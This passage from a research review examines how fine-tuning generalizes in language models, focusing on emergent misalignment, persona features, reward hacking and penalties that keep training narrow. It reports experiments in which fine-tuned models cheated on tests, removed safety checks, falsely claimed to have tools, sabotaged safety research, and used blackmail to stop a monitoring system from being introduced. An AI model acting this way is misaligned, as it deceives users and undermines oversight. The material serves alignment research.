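Gradient similarity is the most direct of these measures because it includes the error signals as well as the activations. Researchers usually take the cosine between the gradients of two examples instead of their inner product because, as *LESSER* (2026) explains, a gradient's size varies with factors such as text length. But the cosine doesn't measure the size of the effect. For example, the gradient (3, 4) has a cosine of 1 with both (3, 4) and (30, 40), but the inner products are 25 and 250, so a training step would change the second output ten times as much as the first.

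Gradients can depend more on the format of the answer than on the content of the question. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, a choice of four letters, and JSON, a structured data format, and compared the gradients in eight models. The cosine between gradients was about 0.4, after a correction for noise, for different benchmarks in the same format, and about zero for the same benchmark in two quite different kinds of format.

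The effect of answer format on gradient similarity is a problem when measuring similarity of skill, but less of one when forecasting. Training a model to answer with a letter probably affects its other letter answers most, and Betley and colleagues saw more misalignment when answers had the form of code. Most of the answers in Kim and colleagues' test were very short, which left little content for the gradient to reflect. Longer answers, such as medical advice, might give a different result. Still, a forecast from gradients could miss a change in values if most of the gradient relates to format.

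### Which layer, and which words

Every measure based on activations also requires a choice of layer. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between inputs across a model's layers. For inputs related to the same task, similarity was highest in the middle layers. For unrelated inputs, it fell in the middle layers and rose again towards the end. Middle layers therefore best separated related pairs from unrelated ones, and cosines from the last layers could make unrelated inputs look similar.

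The choice of token also matters. The last token of the prompt is a common choice because the model is about to answer. Averaging over all the tokens can dilute information that is present at only a few of them. For example, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that activations at the colon after "Q" could help restore a task that the prompt no longer described.

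Activations that cover the response usually carry more information than activations from the prompt alone. *STONIC* (2026), a study of how to measure models' values, trained simple predictors on activations. On one of its measures, the median rank correlation across 18 instruction-tuned models was 0.81 for activations at the end of the prompt and 0.87 for activations averaged over the model's decision.

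In the insecure-code experiment, the secure and insecure datasets contain the same requests, so we need the responses to tell them apart. We also need the prompts to recognise the dataset in which users asked for the vulnerable code. We would have to run each prompt and response through the model together and record activations at the response tokens, which reflect both.

### Similar text is a weak guide

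Comparing the texts themselves would be much easier. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, a study of more than 1,000 fine-tuned models, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) tested whether text similarity predicts the gains from fine-tuning. They compared ten training sets with a dozen benchmarks using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts using activations from BERT, an older language model. The correlation between this similarity and the average gain was only 0.112 and not statistically significant. There were only about 120 pairs, so a weak relationship remains possible. Training on mathematics did help most on mathematics benchmarks.

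Perplexity, which measures how improbable the training text is under the original model, was a better predictor. Training sets with lower perplexity tended to produce larger gains. But a training set's perplexity is the same for every benchmark, so we can't use it to predict which other tasks the training will affect.

Texts with similar meanings don't reliably produce similar gradients. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of texts in Llama 2-7B and found that the similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning) poorly predicted the similarity of their gradients.

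In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) show that subject matter can be a very poor guide to transfer between tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on one dataset at a time and tested each model on all the tasks. The table gives some of the accuracies, in per cent.

| Fine-tuned on | School maths (GSM8K) | Large-number arithmetic (Goat) | Code (Magicoder) | Product reviews (Flipkart) |
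|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.78 | 6.36 | 21.55 | 63.55 |
| School maths (MetaMath) | 44.96 | 5.40 | 20.50 | 46.10 |
| Large-number arithmetic (Goat) | 13.42 | 24.65 | 21.65 | 57.85 |
| Code (Magicoder) | 19.18 | 8.45 | 29.38 | 70.90 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 12.97 | 9.15 | 22.48 | 39.95 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 12.78 | 6.96 | 22.19 | 85.55 |

Training on code raised the school maths score by 9.4 points, more than training on arithmetic did, but training on school maths lowered the code score by about one point. A symmetrical similarity measure gives the same value in both directions, so it could not predict both results. Training on Amazon reviews made the model much worse at judging Flipkart reviews, although training on film reviews made it better.

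Krishna and colleagues attribute much of this to properties of the data other than its subject. The code answers were closer in length to the school maths answers than the arithmetic answers were, which may explain why code helped more. Their evidence on class balance is stronger because they changed it directly. They raised the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart training data from about 20% to 50% without changing the subject. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 77.15% to 57.80%, but accuracy at detecting toxic text rose from 39.10% to 50.05%.

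They also looked for "latent traits", a few underlying abilities that would explain the whole table of results. Four patterns, which they labelled reasoning, sentiment, language understanding and arithmetic, accounted for about 75% of the variation. But with only about ten models, a few patterns will always explain much of the variation. The original model had not been trained as an assistant, so some gains may come only from learning to give an answer in the expected form.

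### Predicting transfer between tasks

Measures from inside the model have given better predictions, mostly on narrower questions. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used the similarity of tasks' activation vectors to predict how accuracy on a held-out task would rise during pretraining, the initial training on a large amount of text. The predictions explained 67% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. This shows that models learn similar tasks at similar times, but not that training on one task improves another.

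*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) took 24 pairs of tasks and identified the model components that mattered most to each task. The more of these components two tasks shared, the more fine-tuning on one tended to damage performance on the other. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning preserved some of the performance the model would otherwise have lost, so the overlap seems to be part of the cause.

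Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a forecast in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*. They put two worked examples from the training set into the model's prompt and recorded which 100 autoencoder features changed most. For each subject in a test of general knowledge, they measured how much examples from that subject changed the same features. These steps require no fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 57 of the 100 features were also among the 100 that changed most when the researchers fine-tuned the model on mathematics.

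The resulting score correlated above 0.7 with the size of the change in accuracy. However, Zhang and colleagues calculated it only for the subjects where accuracy had changed most or least. Selecting subjects this way tends to inflate a correlation and requires knowing the outcome. The score also doesn't predict whether accuracy will rise or fall. In this experiment accuracy nearly always fell, by 9.8 points for engineering in Qwen but only 0.19 for law.

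Predictors trained directly on activations, or on all the autoencoder features, showed no meaningful correlation with the changes. Predictions improved when the researchers estimated which features fine-tuning would alter. This was harder for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers and the researchers had no equivalent examples to put in the prompt. They used correct solutions instead, but these identified far fewer of the features that changed, and the correlation was low. The correlation was strong when they used the features that had actually changed, which they could know only after training.

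## What separately trained misaligned models share

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and it then gave harmful advice about marriage. There are two broad ways to explain this emergent misalignment. It could be a generalization gradient around the trained behaviour that reaches further than expected, in which case misalignment should decline steadily as questions become less like the training data. Or training could strengthen a single trait, such as a readiness to do harm, that affects the model's answers on every subject. Misalignment should then be about as common on one subject as on another, and training on quite different bad examples should change models internally in much the same way.

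### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a change shared by separately trained misaligned models. They generated 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, to a similar degree, and no set of correct answers did. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a copy trained on wrong advice about cars that listed robbing a bank first when asked for ten ways to make money quickly.

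The researchers looked for what had changed inside these models using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then added each of these to the original model's activations while it generated text, and subtracted the strongest ones from the activations of misaligned models. Ten features had the most control over misalignment. The strongest responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm.

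Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, though not in one trained on bad legal information. The feature's rise also separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had selected the feature for rising in nine of the misaligned models.

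The models did not all change in the same way. Those trained on code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Training on obviously wrong answers strengthened a feature for sarcasm in fiction more than training on subtly wrong ones did, and produced more absurd replies. This suggests a family of related traits, one of which matters more than the rest.

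Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or wrong answers about health, law or cars. The model became misaligned, especially the version without safety training, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. A reward gives a model far less information than 6,000 written answers do, so this result suggests that training strengthened something the model already had.

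Retraining results are also evidence for a shared trait. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all its misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the misalignment rate to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so some of the narrow habit remained even though the broad trait had largely reversed. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model. Training on good examples of almost any kind brought its misalignment close to zero, whatever had caused it.

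### Directions that agree, and one that doesn't

Soligo and colleagues (2025) proposed that misaligned models converge on one direction in activation space, the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reported in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

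Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with more varied training data. They added insecure code and a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on that dataset also causes emergent misalignment. They also rewrote some of the advice as code without changing its content. The table gives the cosines, averaged over layers.

| Model | Training sets compared | Cosine |
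|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Conversational datasets produced similar misalignment directions, which differed from those produced by code datasets. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned, whereas removing its own direction made it less so. The directions therefore seem to converge more within a format than across formats.

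Cosines like these are hard to interpret, because a direction calculated this way depends on what the answers say as well as on what training changed. Two models fine-tuned from the same original model will represent the difference between a kind answer and a cruel one in similar ways, even if the fine-tuning affected them differently. And if a model trained on code puts code in its misaligned answers, the direction will partly represent code.

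*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) avoids much of this problem by measuring how fine-tuning shifts a model's activations. Three copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct were each trained on a different dataset: bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Their shifts scored 0.90 on an index of agreement, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights. This is good evidence that models trained on advice change in a shared way, but all three datasets have the same format, so it doesn't show whether training on insecure code shifts the same trait.

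### Shared weights and shared circuits

A direction in activation space is the product of many weights, and two models could produce the same one by different means. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, by Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), tests whether emergent misalignment depends on the same weights in each case. For every weight W, they calculated

$$I(W) = W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

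where L is the loss on a set of misaligned answers. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about −I, so a large negative I means that the weight helps to produce those answers. The researchers took the weights that helped most, left out any that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero in the original model. Only then did they fine-tune it.

With these weights removed, training on bad advice about medicine, finance or sports caused much less misalignment on other subjects, though the model still learned the bad advice. Removing weights identified from one subject often also protected against misalignment from training on another. Removing random weights did not, nor did removing the weights a model uses to comply with harmful requests. The method relies on misaligned answers from a model already fine-tuned on one of the subjects, so it isn't a forecast. But it shows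 that the weights behind the spread of misalignment are partly shared between subjects and at least partly separate from those behind the trained behaviour.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (October 2026) asked the same question about attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They fine-tuned three copies of the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of advice. They then copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the misaligned direction.

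Of the 368 heads ranked for each model, three were in the top five in all three models. If the rankings were random, we would expect about 0.001 heads to be in all three lists. However, some agreement was likely because the models started from the same weights and the researchers traced them with the same set of answers. The overlap also doesn't establish that the models share a circuit, because a head can matter in two models without doing the same thing in both.

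Haseeb and Tahir therefore ran two further tests. In the first, they had each model answer nine questions, 16 times per question, while replacing the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
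|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This shows that the heads matter to each model's behaviour. The second test addressed whether they do the same job. The researchers took the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model and put them into another. They then measured S, how much more probable the receiving model found a prepared misaligned answer than an aligned one. The share of the effect that the borrowed outputs restored is

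$$\frac{S_{\text{borrowed}}-S_{\text{original}}}{S_{\text{own}}-S_{\text{original}}}$$

where "own" means the receiving model's own heads and "original" means the outputs of the model before fine-tuning. In the model trained on finance, S was 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original outputs and −0.037 with outputs from the medical model. The borrowed outputs therefore restored 0.070 of 0.120, or about 58%. Averaged question by question, the six possible exchanges restored between 59% and 119%.

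So the heads are at least partly interchangeable. But the researchers tested the exchange on only nine pairs of prepared answers, all written by the medical model, and measured preference between those answers, not what the models would write. Over half the misalignment in the medical model remained after the researchers replaced its five heads, so other components must contribute.

### Whether training can stay narrow

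A model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned, but ordinary fine-tuning makes it broadly misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens because the general solution, broad misalignment, is easier to reach than the narrow one. The general solution did better on measures of efficiency and stability, according to a summary of the paper in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026).

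Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules to see whether any would produce a narrower solution. They looked for pairs of runs in which one model learned the advice at least as well as the other but stayed better aligned. The largest gap in alignment they found shrank towards zero as they tested the models on more questions. In most of their experiments, the better a model learned the bad examples, the more misaligned it became.

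One likely reason is that nothing in a dataset of bad medical advice penalises a model for also giving bad advice about money. The obvious remedy is to add good answers on other subjects. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this among seven ways of keeping a change narrow. They trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and gave each method about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers.

Simply mixing these examples into the training data did not prevent misalignment. The model learned the added examples without keeping its good behaviour elsewhere. Giving them enough weight to work made the model worse at the task it was supposed to learn. The best method left the good answers out of the training targets and used them to limit how much the model changed:

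$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here L_task is the usual loss on the medical data, and β sets the penalty's strength. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's token probabilities on the good examples have moved from the original model's. Azarbal and colleagues note that another group had independently found this penalty more effective than mixing for the same medical data.

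The penalty also did better than gradient projection, which removes from each training step any component along the gradients of the good examples. In theory, this should leave the loss on those examples unchanged to first order, but it gives little assurance about the thousands of questions that the 300 examples don't represent. Every method compared still lost some of the trained behaviour in exchange for better alignment.

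So narrow solutions exist, but training does not produce them without help. How hard they are to produce seems to depend on the data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, a 2026 study of when misalignment appears during fine-tuning, found that stopping early could avoid misalignment from insecure code, because the model learned to write the code before it became misaligned. With reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task.

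### Reward hacking

All these datasets consist of deliberately bad answers, which a developer could in principle find and remove. Reinforcement learning, however, can produce misbehaviour without anyone writing examples of it. A model told to make a program pass its tests may learn to cheat, for instance by ending the program before the tests run. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. It is the closest case to an experimenter accidentally reinforcing an animal's response.

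MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage safety research. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the broad effect in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and described possible cheats in the system prompt. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

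They then tested for different kinds of misconduct. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for monitoring it. In another, a trading assistant could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. It also rose little when the system prompt permitted cheating during training. Betley and colleagues similarly found that training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when users had asked for such code. Prompts that permit cheating may not always work, since an earlier replication by another group found no measurable benefit from them.

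Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model in advance that reward hacking was acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents. Its answers were then favourable to cheating, even when challenged. Yet after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without this preparation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's statements about a behaviour evidently don't reliably predict which other behaviours will come with it.

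Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a different pattern in two models, a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks and a GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of cheating. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but they more often claimed to have answers that required tools they didn't have, and more often removed safety checks when this served their goal. Activation of the toxic persona feature also rose in the cheating GPT-4o, though less than in the models trained on bad advice.

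Deceiving a user and disabling a check are more like cheating on a test than recommending a bank robbery is. These results therefore look more like a gradient, with larger changes in more similar behaviours, than a general turn towards malice. The blackmail in Jose and Stastny's tests fits a gradient less well. But the two studies used different models, tasks and scenarios, and either set of tests might have missed what the other found.

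### The trait before fine-tuning

A measurement made before fine-tuning can include the trait only if it is already present in the model, and several experiments indicate that it is. Nadaf took answers written by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and ran each through the unmodified model twice, once with a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once with one describing a careful speaker. Because the answers were identical, any difference in their activations came from the speaker described in the prompt.

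For each of four subjects, including code, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. On the scale from 0 to 1 described earlier, the overlap between subjects averaged 0.513, whereas random directions would overlap by 0.0008. The directions for differences in style, such as that between formal and casual writing, overlapped even more (0.801), because formality looks much the same on any subject. But the directions for recklessness lay mostly outside those for style.

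Adding these directions to the unmodified model caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But removing these directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so unlike Orgad and colleagues' pruning, it doesn't show that the broad trait can be separated from the narrow behaviour. Removing the directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. All these results come from one model.

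In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tracked four such traits through the training of OLMo-3-7B, using copies of the model that its developers had published from many stages. They prompted each copy to continue stories about a character who was, for example, evil or harmless, and took the difference in average activations between the two cases as the trait's direction.

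A usable direction for evil appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, as soon as the model could write coherently enough for the method to work. Adding this early direction to the finished chat model still made its answers more evil. Other traits took longer, and humour had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. Direct preference optimization, a later stage of training, weakened the expression of evil and sycophancy but did not remove their directions.

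The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. This is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the directions still mostly differ. Since such different directions can have similar effects when added to a model, successful steering is only weak evidence that two models share a trait. For a forecast, it is better to measure the direction in the exact model that developers are about to fine-tune.

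### A plateau with edges

In Tenenbaum and Griffiths' theory, generalization to a new case is the total weight of the candidate regions that contain it. Suppose that training on bad medical advice puts a weight of 0.3 on "bad advice about medicine" and 0.7 on "bad advice about anything". Generalization is then 1 for medicine and 0.7 for every other subject, however far from medicine. A shared trait should therefore produce a curve that drops once and then stays flat until it reaches cases outside the wider region, such as requests that aren't for advice.

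To separate the effects of subject and task, Askin and colleagues wrote datasets for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They trained a model on misaligned answers from each dataset and tested each model on all twelve combinations. Misalignment varied little between subjects but more between tasks, and was usually highest on the task the model had been trained on. For instance, a model trained on bad tutoring misbehaved more when tutoring on any subject than one trained on bad criticism did. Misalignment transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both can tell the user directly what to do.

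An experiment with artificial sequences, where the researchers could set the similarity of subjects and tasks exactly, gave the same result. However, some of the drop between tasks in ordinary language may occur because some tasks leave less room for a harmful but coherent answer. For example, a request to summarise a passage of mathematics leaves less room for one than an open question about a risky investment, even if the trait is equally strong in both cases.

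Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave less evil answers to prompts further from the training data, in what looks like a steady decline. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance in activation space between the average training prompt and each of 822 test prompts taken from real conversations. After fine-tuning, this distance had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with how evil the answers were, across 12 combinations of model and dataset. There was almost no correlation before fine-tuning. There was also none when a system prompt, instead of training, made the model evil, because the persona was then about equally strong at every distance.

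The correlation overstates how well distance predicts individual answers, because the researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the best layer for each model. For the three advice datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which left more room for harmful answers. For insecure code, the nearer prompts were not more open-ended, but the decline still appeared.

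The two studies are compatible if the distance between prompts depends more on what the user wants done than on the subject. The effect of format supports this. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, misalignment on the standard questions fell by an average of 52.5%, although the content had not changed. For bad advice, then, the evidence best supports the view that misalignment spreads about equally across subjects but weakens as the task and format become less like those in training.

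A forecaster can't assume that other traits will spread across subjects as evenly as harmful advice does. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2b-it, to confirm users' correct answers to problems about greatest common divisors. It then began to confirm wrong answers too, more often on other mathematical topics than on capital cities or medicine. Training examples that corrected users about capital cities did not prevent this on the greatest common divisor problems; only examples that corrected answers to the same kind of problem did. The results varied widely between runs, but the subject clearly mattered.

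## Forecasts from activations recorded before training

Many of the traits that fine-tuning strengthens are already present in the original model, so measurements of that model might predict how fine-tuning will change it. Zhao and colleagues, who recreated the goblin case, ran the most direct test so far. They recorded a model's activations under each system prompt before training and compared them with how far each behaviour later spread.

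### Distance from the default persona

Their theory starts from an experiment in which behaviour learned without a system prompt partly carried over to a prompt with the opposite instruction. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without a system prompt until it accepted every harmful request. When a system prompt then told it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

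Zhao and colleagues propose the Persona Hierarchy Model, in which a language model's default persona (the one it adopts without a system prompt) also influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training under a prompt that brings out a persona close to the default should therefore change behaviour under most prompts, while training under a prompt that brings out a very different persona should mainly change behaviour under that prompt.

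To measure the spread, they calculate a narrowness score for each training prompt s:

$$\Delta(s) = B(s,s) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s' \neq s} B(s',s)$$

Here B(s′, s) is how often a model trained under prompt s shows the behaviour when tested under prompt s′, and n is the number of other test prompts, excluding any that explicitly ask for the behaviour. For example, one Qwen3-4B model learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It mentioned them in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4% on average under the others, so its narrowness was 16.6 percentage points. A model that had barely learned the behaviour would also score close to zero, so a low score indicates broad spread only if the behaviour is common under the training prompt.

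The predictor is the cosine distance between a prompt's average activation and the model's default, averaged over nine middle layers of each model. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of 15 system prompts, four behaviours and two original models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, sycophancy and reward hacking.

Behaviours trained under prompts more distant from the default persona stayed more confined to their training prompt. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. (The paper's abstract says that narrowness rises with similarity to the default persona, but the results show the opposite.) The rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, distance would correctly pick the narrower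 of two training prompts about 71% of the time in Qwen and 66% in Llama, compared with 50% by chance.

The distance meets the first condition for a forecast because it can be computed without a fine-tuned model. It also has no coefficients to fit, although the researchers partly justify their choice of layers with an experiment on a fine-tuned model. But using the distance to predict how far a behaviour will spread would require fitting a line to earlier runs, and they didn't test such a line on a new behaviour or a new model. They say that distance predicts only relative narrowness and is "not a calibrated estimate" of spread.

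They also didn't compare distance with a simple baseline, such as asking a person which prompts sound least like an ordinary assistant. They didn't compare it with other kinds of forecast either, such as fine-tuning a different model first (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*) or having a language model judge the training data (*Alignment Forecasting*, 2026).

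This forecasts stimulus generalization by ranking prompts by how widely a known behaviour will spread from them. It can't identify which other behaviours will appear. The sycophancy test goes slightly further, because the models learned to give praise and were tested on whether they confirmed wrong answers, but the researchers chose that behaviour in advance.

A further experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps explain the correlation. They replaced a fine-tuned model's activations at some tokens with those of the original model. When a behaviour had stayed narrow, replacing activations at the system prompt removed more of it than replacing them at the markers that open the assistant's turn. The reverse was true of behaviours that had spread widely. The markers are the same in every conversation, so a behaviour that depends on them would appear under any prompt.

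### Moving a prompt closer to the default

The correlation might arise only because unusual prompts give the model a clearer cue to attach the behaviour to. To test whether distance itself matters, Zhao and colleagues changed it for a prompt that describes a nerdy, playful mentor, much like ChatGPT's Nerdy personality. Before training any behaviour, they fine-tuned the model under this prompt to respond to 8,000 passages of web text as it would without a system prompt. In other runs, they trained it to respond as it would under a different persona's prompt. The table gives the narrowness of each behaviour they trained afterwards.

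| Persona copied first | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |

Copying the default persona made all three behaviours spread more broadly, as it did in every other condition where the researchers tried it. But the amount of broadening did not follow the distance closely. Copying the default reduced the distance by 94% but the narrowness of the goblin habit by only 17%. Copying the competitor left the prompt further from the default than copying the amnesiac did, yet it broadened the goblin habit more. A model that gives the same responses under two prompts has also learned to ignore most of the difference between them, which is a larger change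 than moving an average activation. The experiment is good evidence that similarity to the default matters, but weaker evidence that this distance is the best measure of it.

Training a model on one behaviour can also make a behaviour trained later spread more widely. When the researchers first trained a model with no system prompt to mention goblins, and then trained sycophancy under other prompts, the narrowness of the sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. The goblin training had also moved those prompts closer to the default.

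The effect was larger when both stages trained the same behaviour, but part of it was left over from the first stage. When both stages trained the model to mention goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. After the first stage alone, the model mentioned goblins in 46.4% of its answers under prompts other than the one used in the second stage. The second stage raised this to 68.0%. Without the first stage, the rate after the second stage would have been only 0.4%.

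This may help explain what happened at OpenAI. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the goblin habit mostly stayed confined to the playful-mentor prompt unless the model had been through earlier training, so a developer forecasting from a fresh model would have expected little spread. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, and any of them could bring a personality's prompt closer to the default. A developer would need to measure the distance between the two prompts again just before each training run.

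### A penalty that limits the spread

If the default persona carries behaviours from one prompt to another, keeping it fixed during training should stop them from spreading. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty to the training loss to protect the answers the model gives without a system prompt. Azarbal and colleagues had used the same kind of penalty to protect a model's answers on other subjects.

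In Qwen3-4B, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. The researchers applied the penalty only without a system prompt, so its effect under a range of other prompts supports the idea of a shared persona.

The penalty also mostly confined emergent misalignment to prompts containing the session number used in training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, all with the same arbitrary session number in the system prompt. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time with that number and 48.8% of the time under other prompts. With the penalty, the rates were 68.8% and 3.3%.

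Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader let the model write its own test function and accepted any function that ran without an error. The table shows the range of results across four test prompts, one of which forbade cheating. "Ordinary penalty" means the standard way of keeping a model close to its original behaviour during reinforcement learning, applied under the training prompt.

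| Training method | Correct solutions (%) | Reward hacking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3–43.3 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.3–45.4 | 41.8–54.7 |
| With the ordinary penalty | 38.9–42.0 | 0 |
| With a prompt that permits cheating | 37.8–40.0 | 23.3–45.1 |
| With the default-persona penalty | 42.7–45.1 | 0–0.2 |

Both penalties stopped the cheating, but only the default-persona penalty kept most of the gain in correct solutions. That gain is only a few percentage points on 150 problems, averaged over three runs, so the accuracy advantage is less certain than the effect on cheating.

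In reinforcement learning, the default-persona penalty stopped cheating even under the training prompt, but in supervised fine-tuning the trained behaviour persisted under that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the model less likely to try cheating, so reinforcement learning has no cheating to reward, while supervised examples supply the behaviour directly.

A developer can use this penalty without forecasting anything or knowing what the cheat will be, so the penalty's success doesn't show that distance from the default can forecast spread.

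### Which questions will get harmful answers

Misalignment also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict this variation from how the model represented each question before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on risky financial advice, answered 1,414 everyday questions. Two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on the same advice and the other on insecure code, both answered 320 questions designed to reveal harmful behaviour. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).

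For each question i, the researchers took the original model's activation aᵢ at the last layer and calculated

$$v_{ij} = (a_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

for 150 random directions dⱼ. This gave 150 numbers per question. They then used a Lasso regression, a linear regression that sets many of its coefficients to zero, to predict the average harmlessness score after fine-tuning. They fitted it on some of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every question.

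These predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation, depending on the model, the dataset and the choice of activations. For the everyday questions, guessing the average score every time gave a typical error of 26.5 points. The best regression reduced this to 19.7, so it explained about 45% of the variation (1 − (19.7/26.5)²). Activations from the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, worked about as well.

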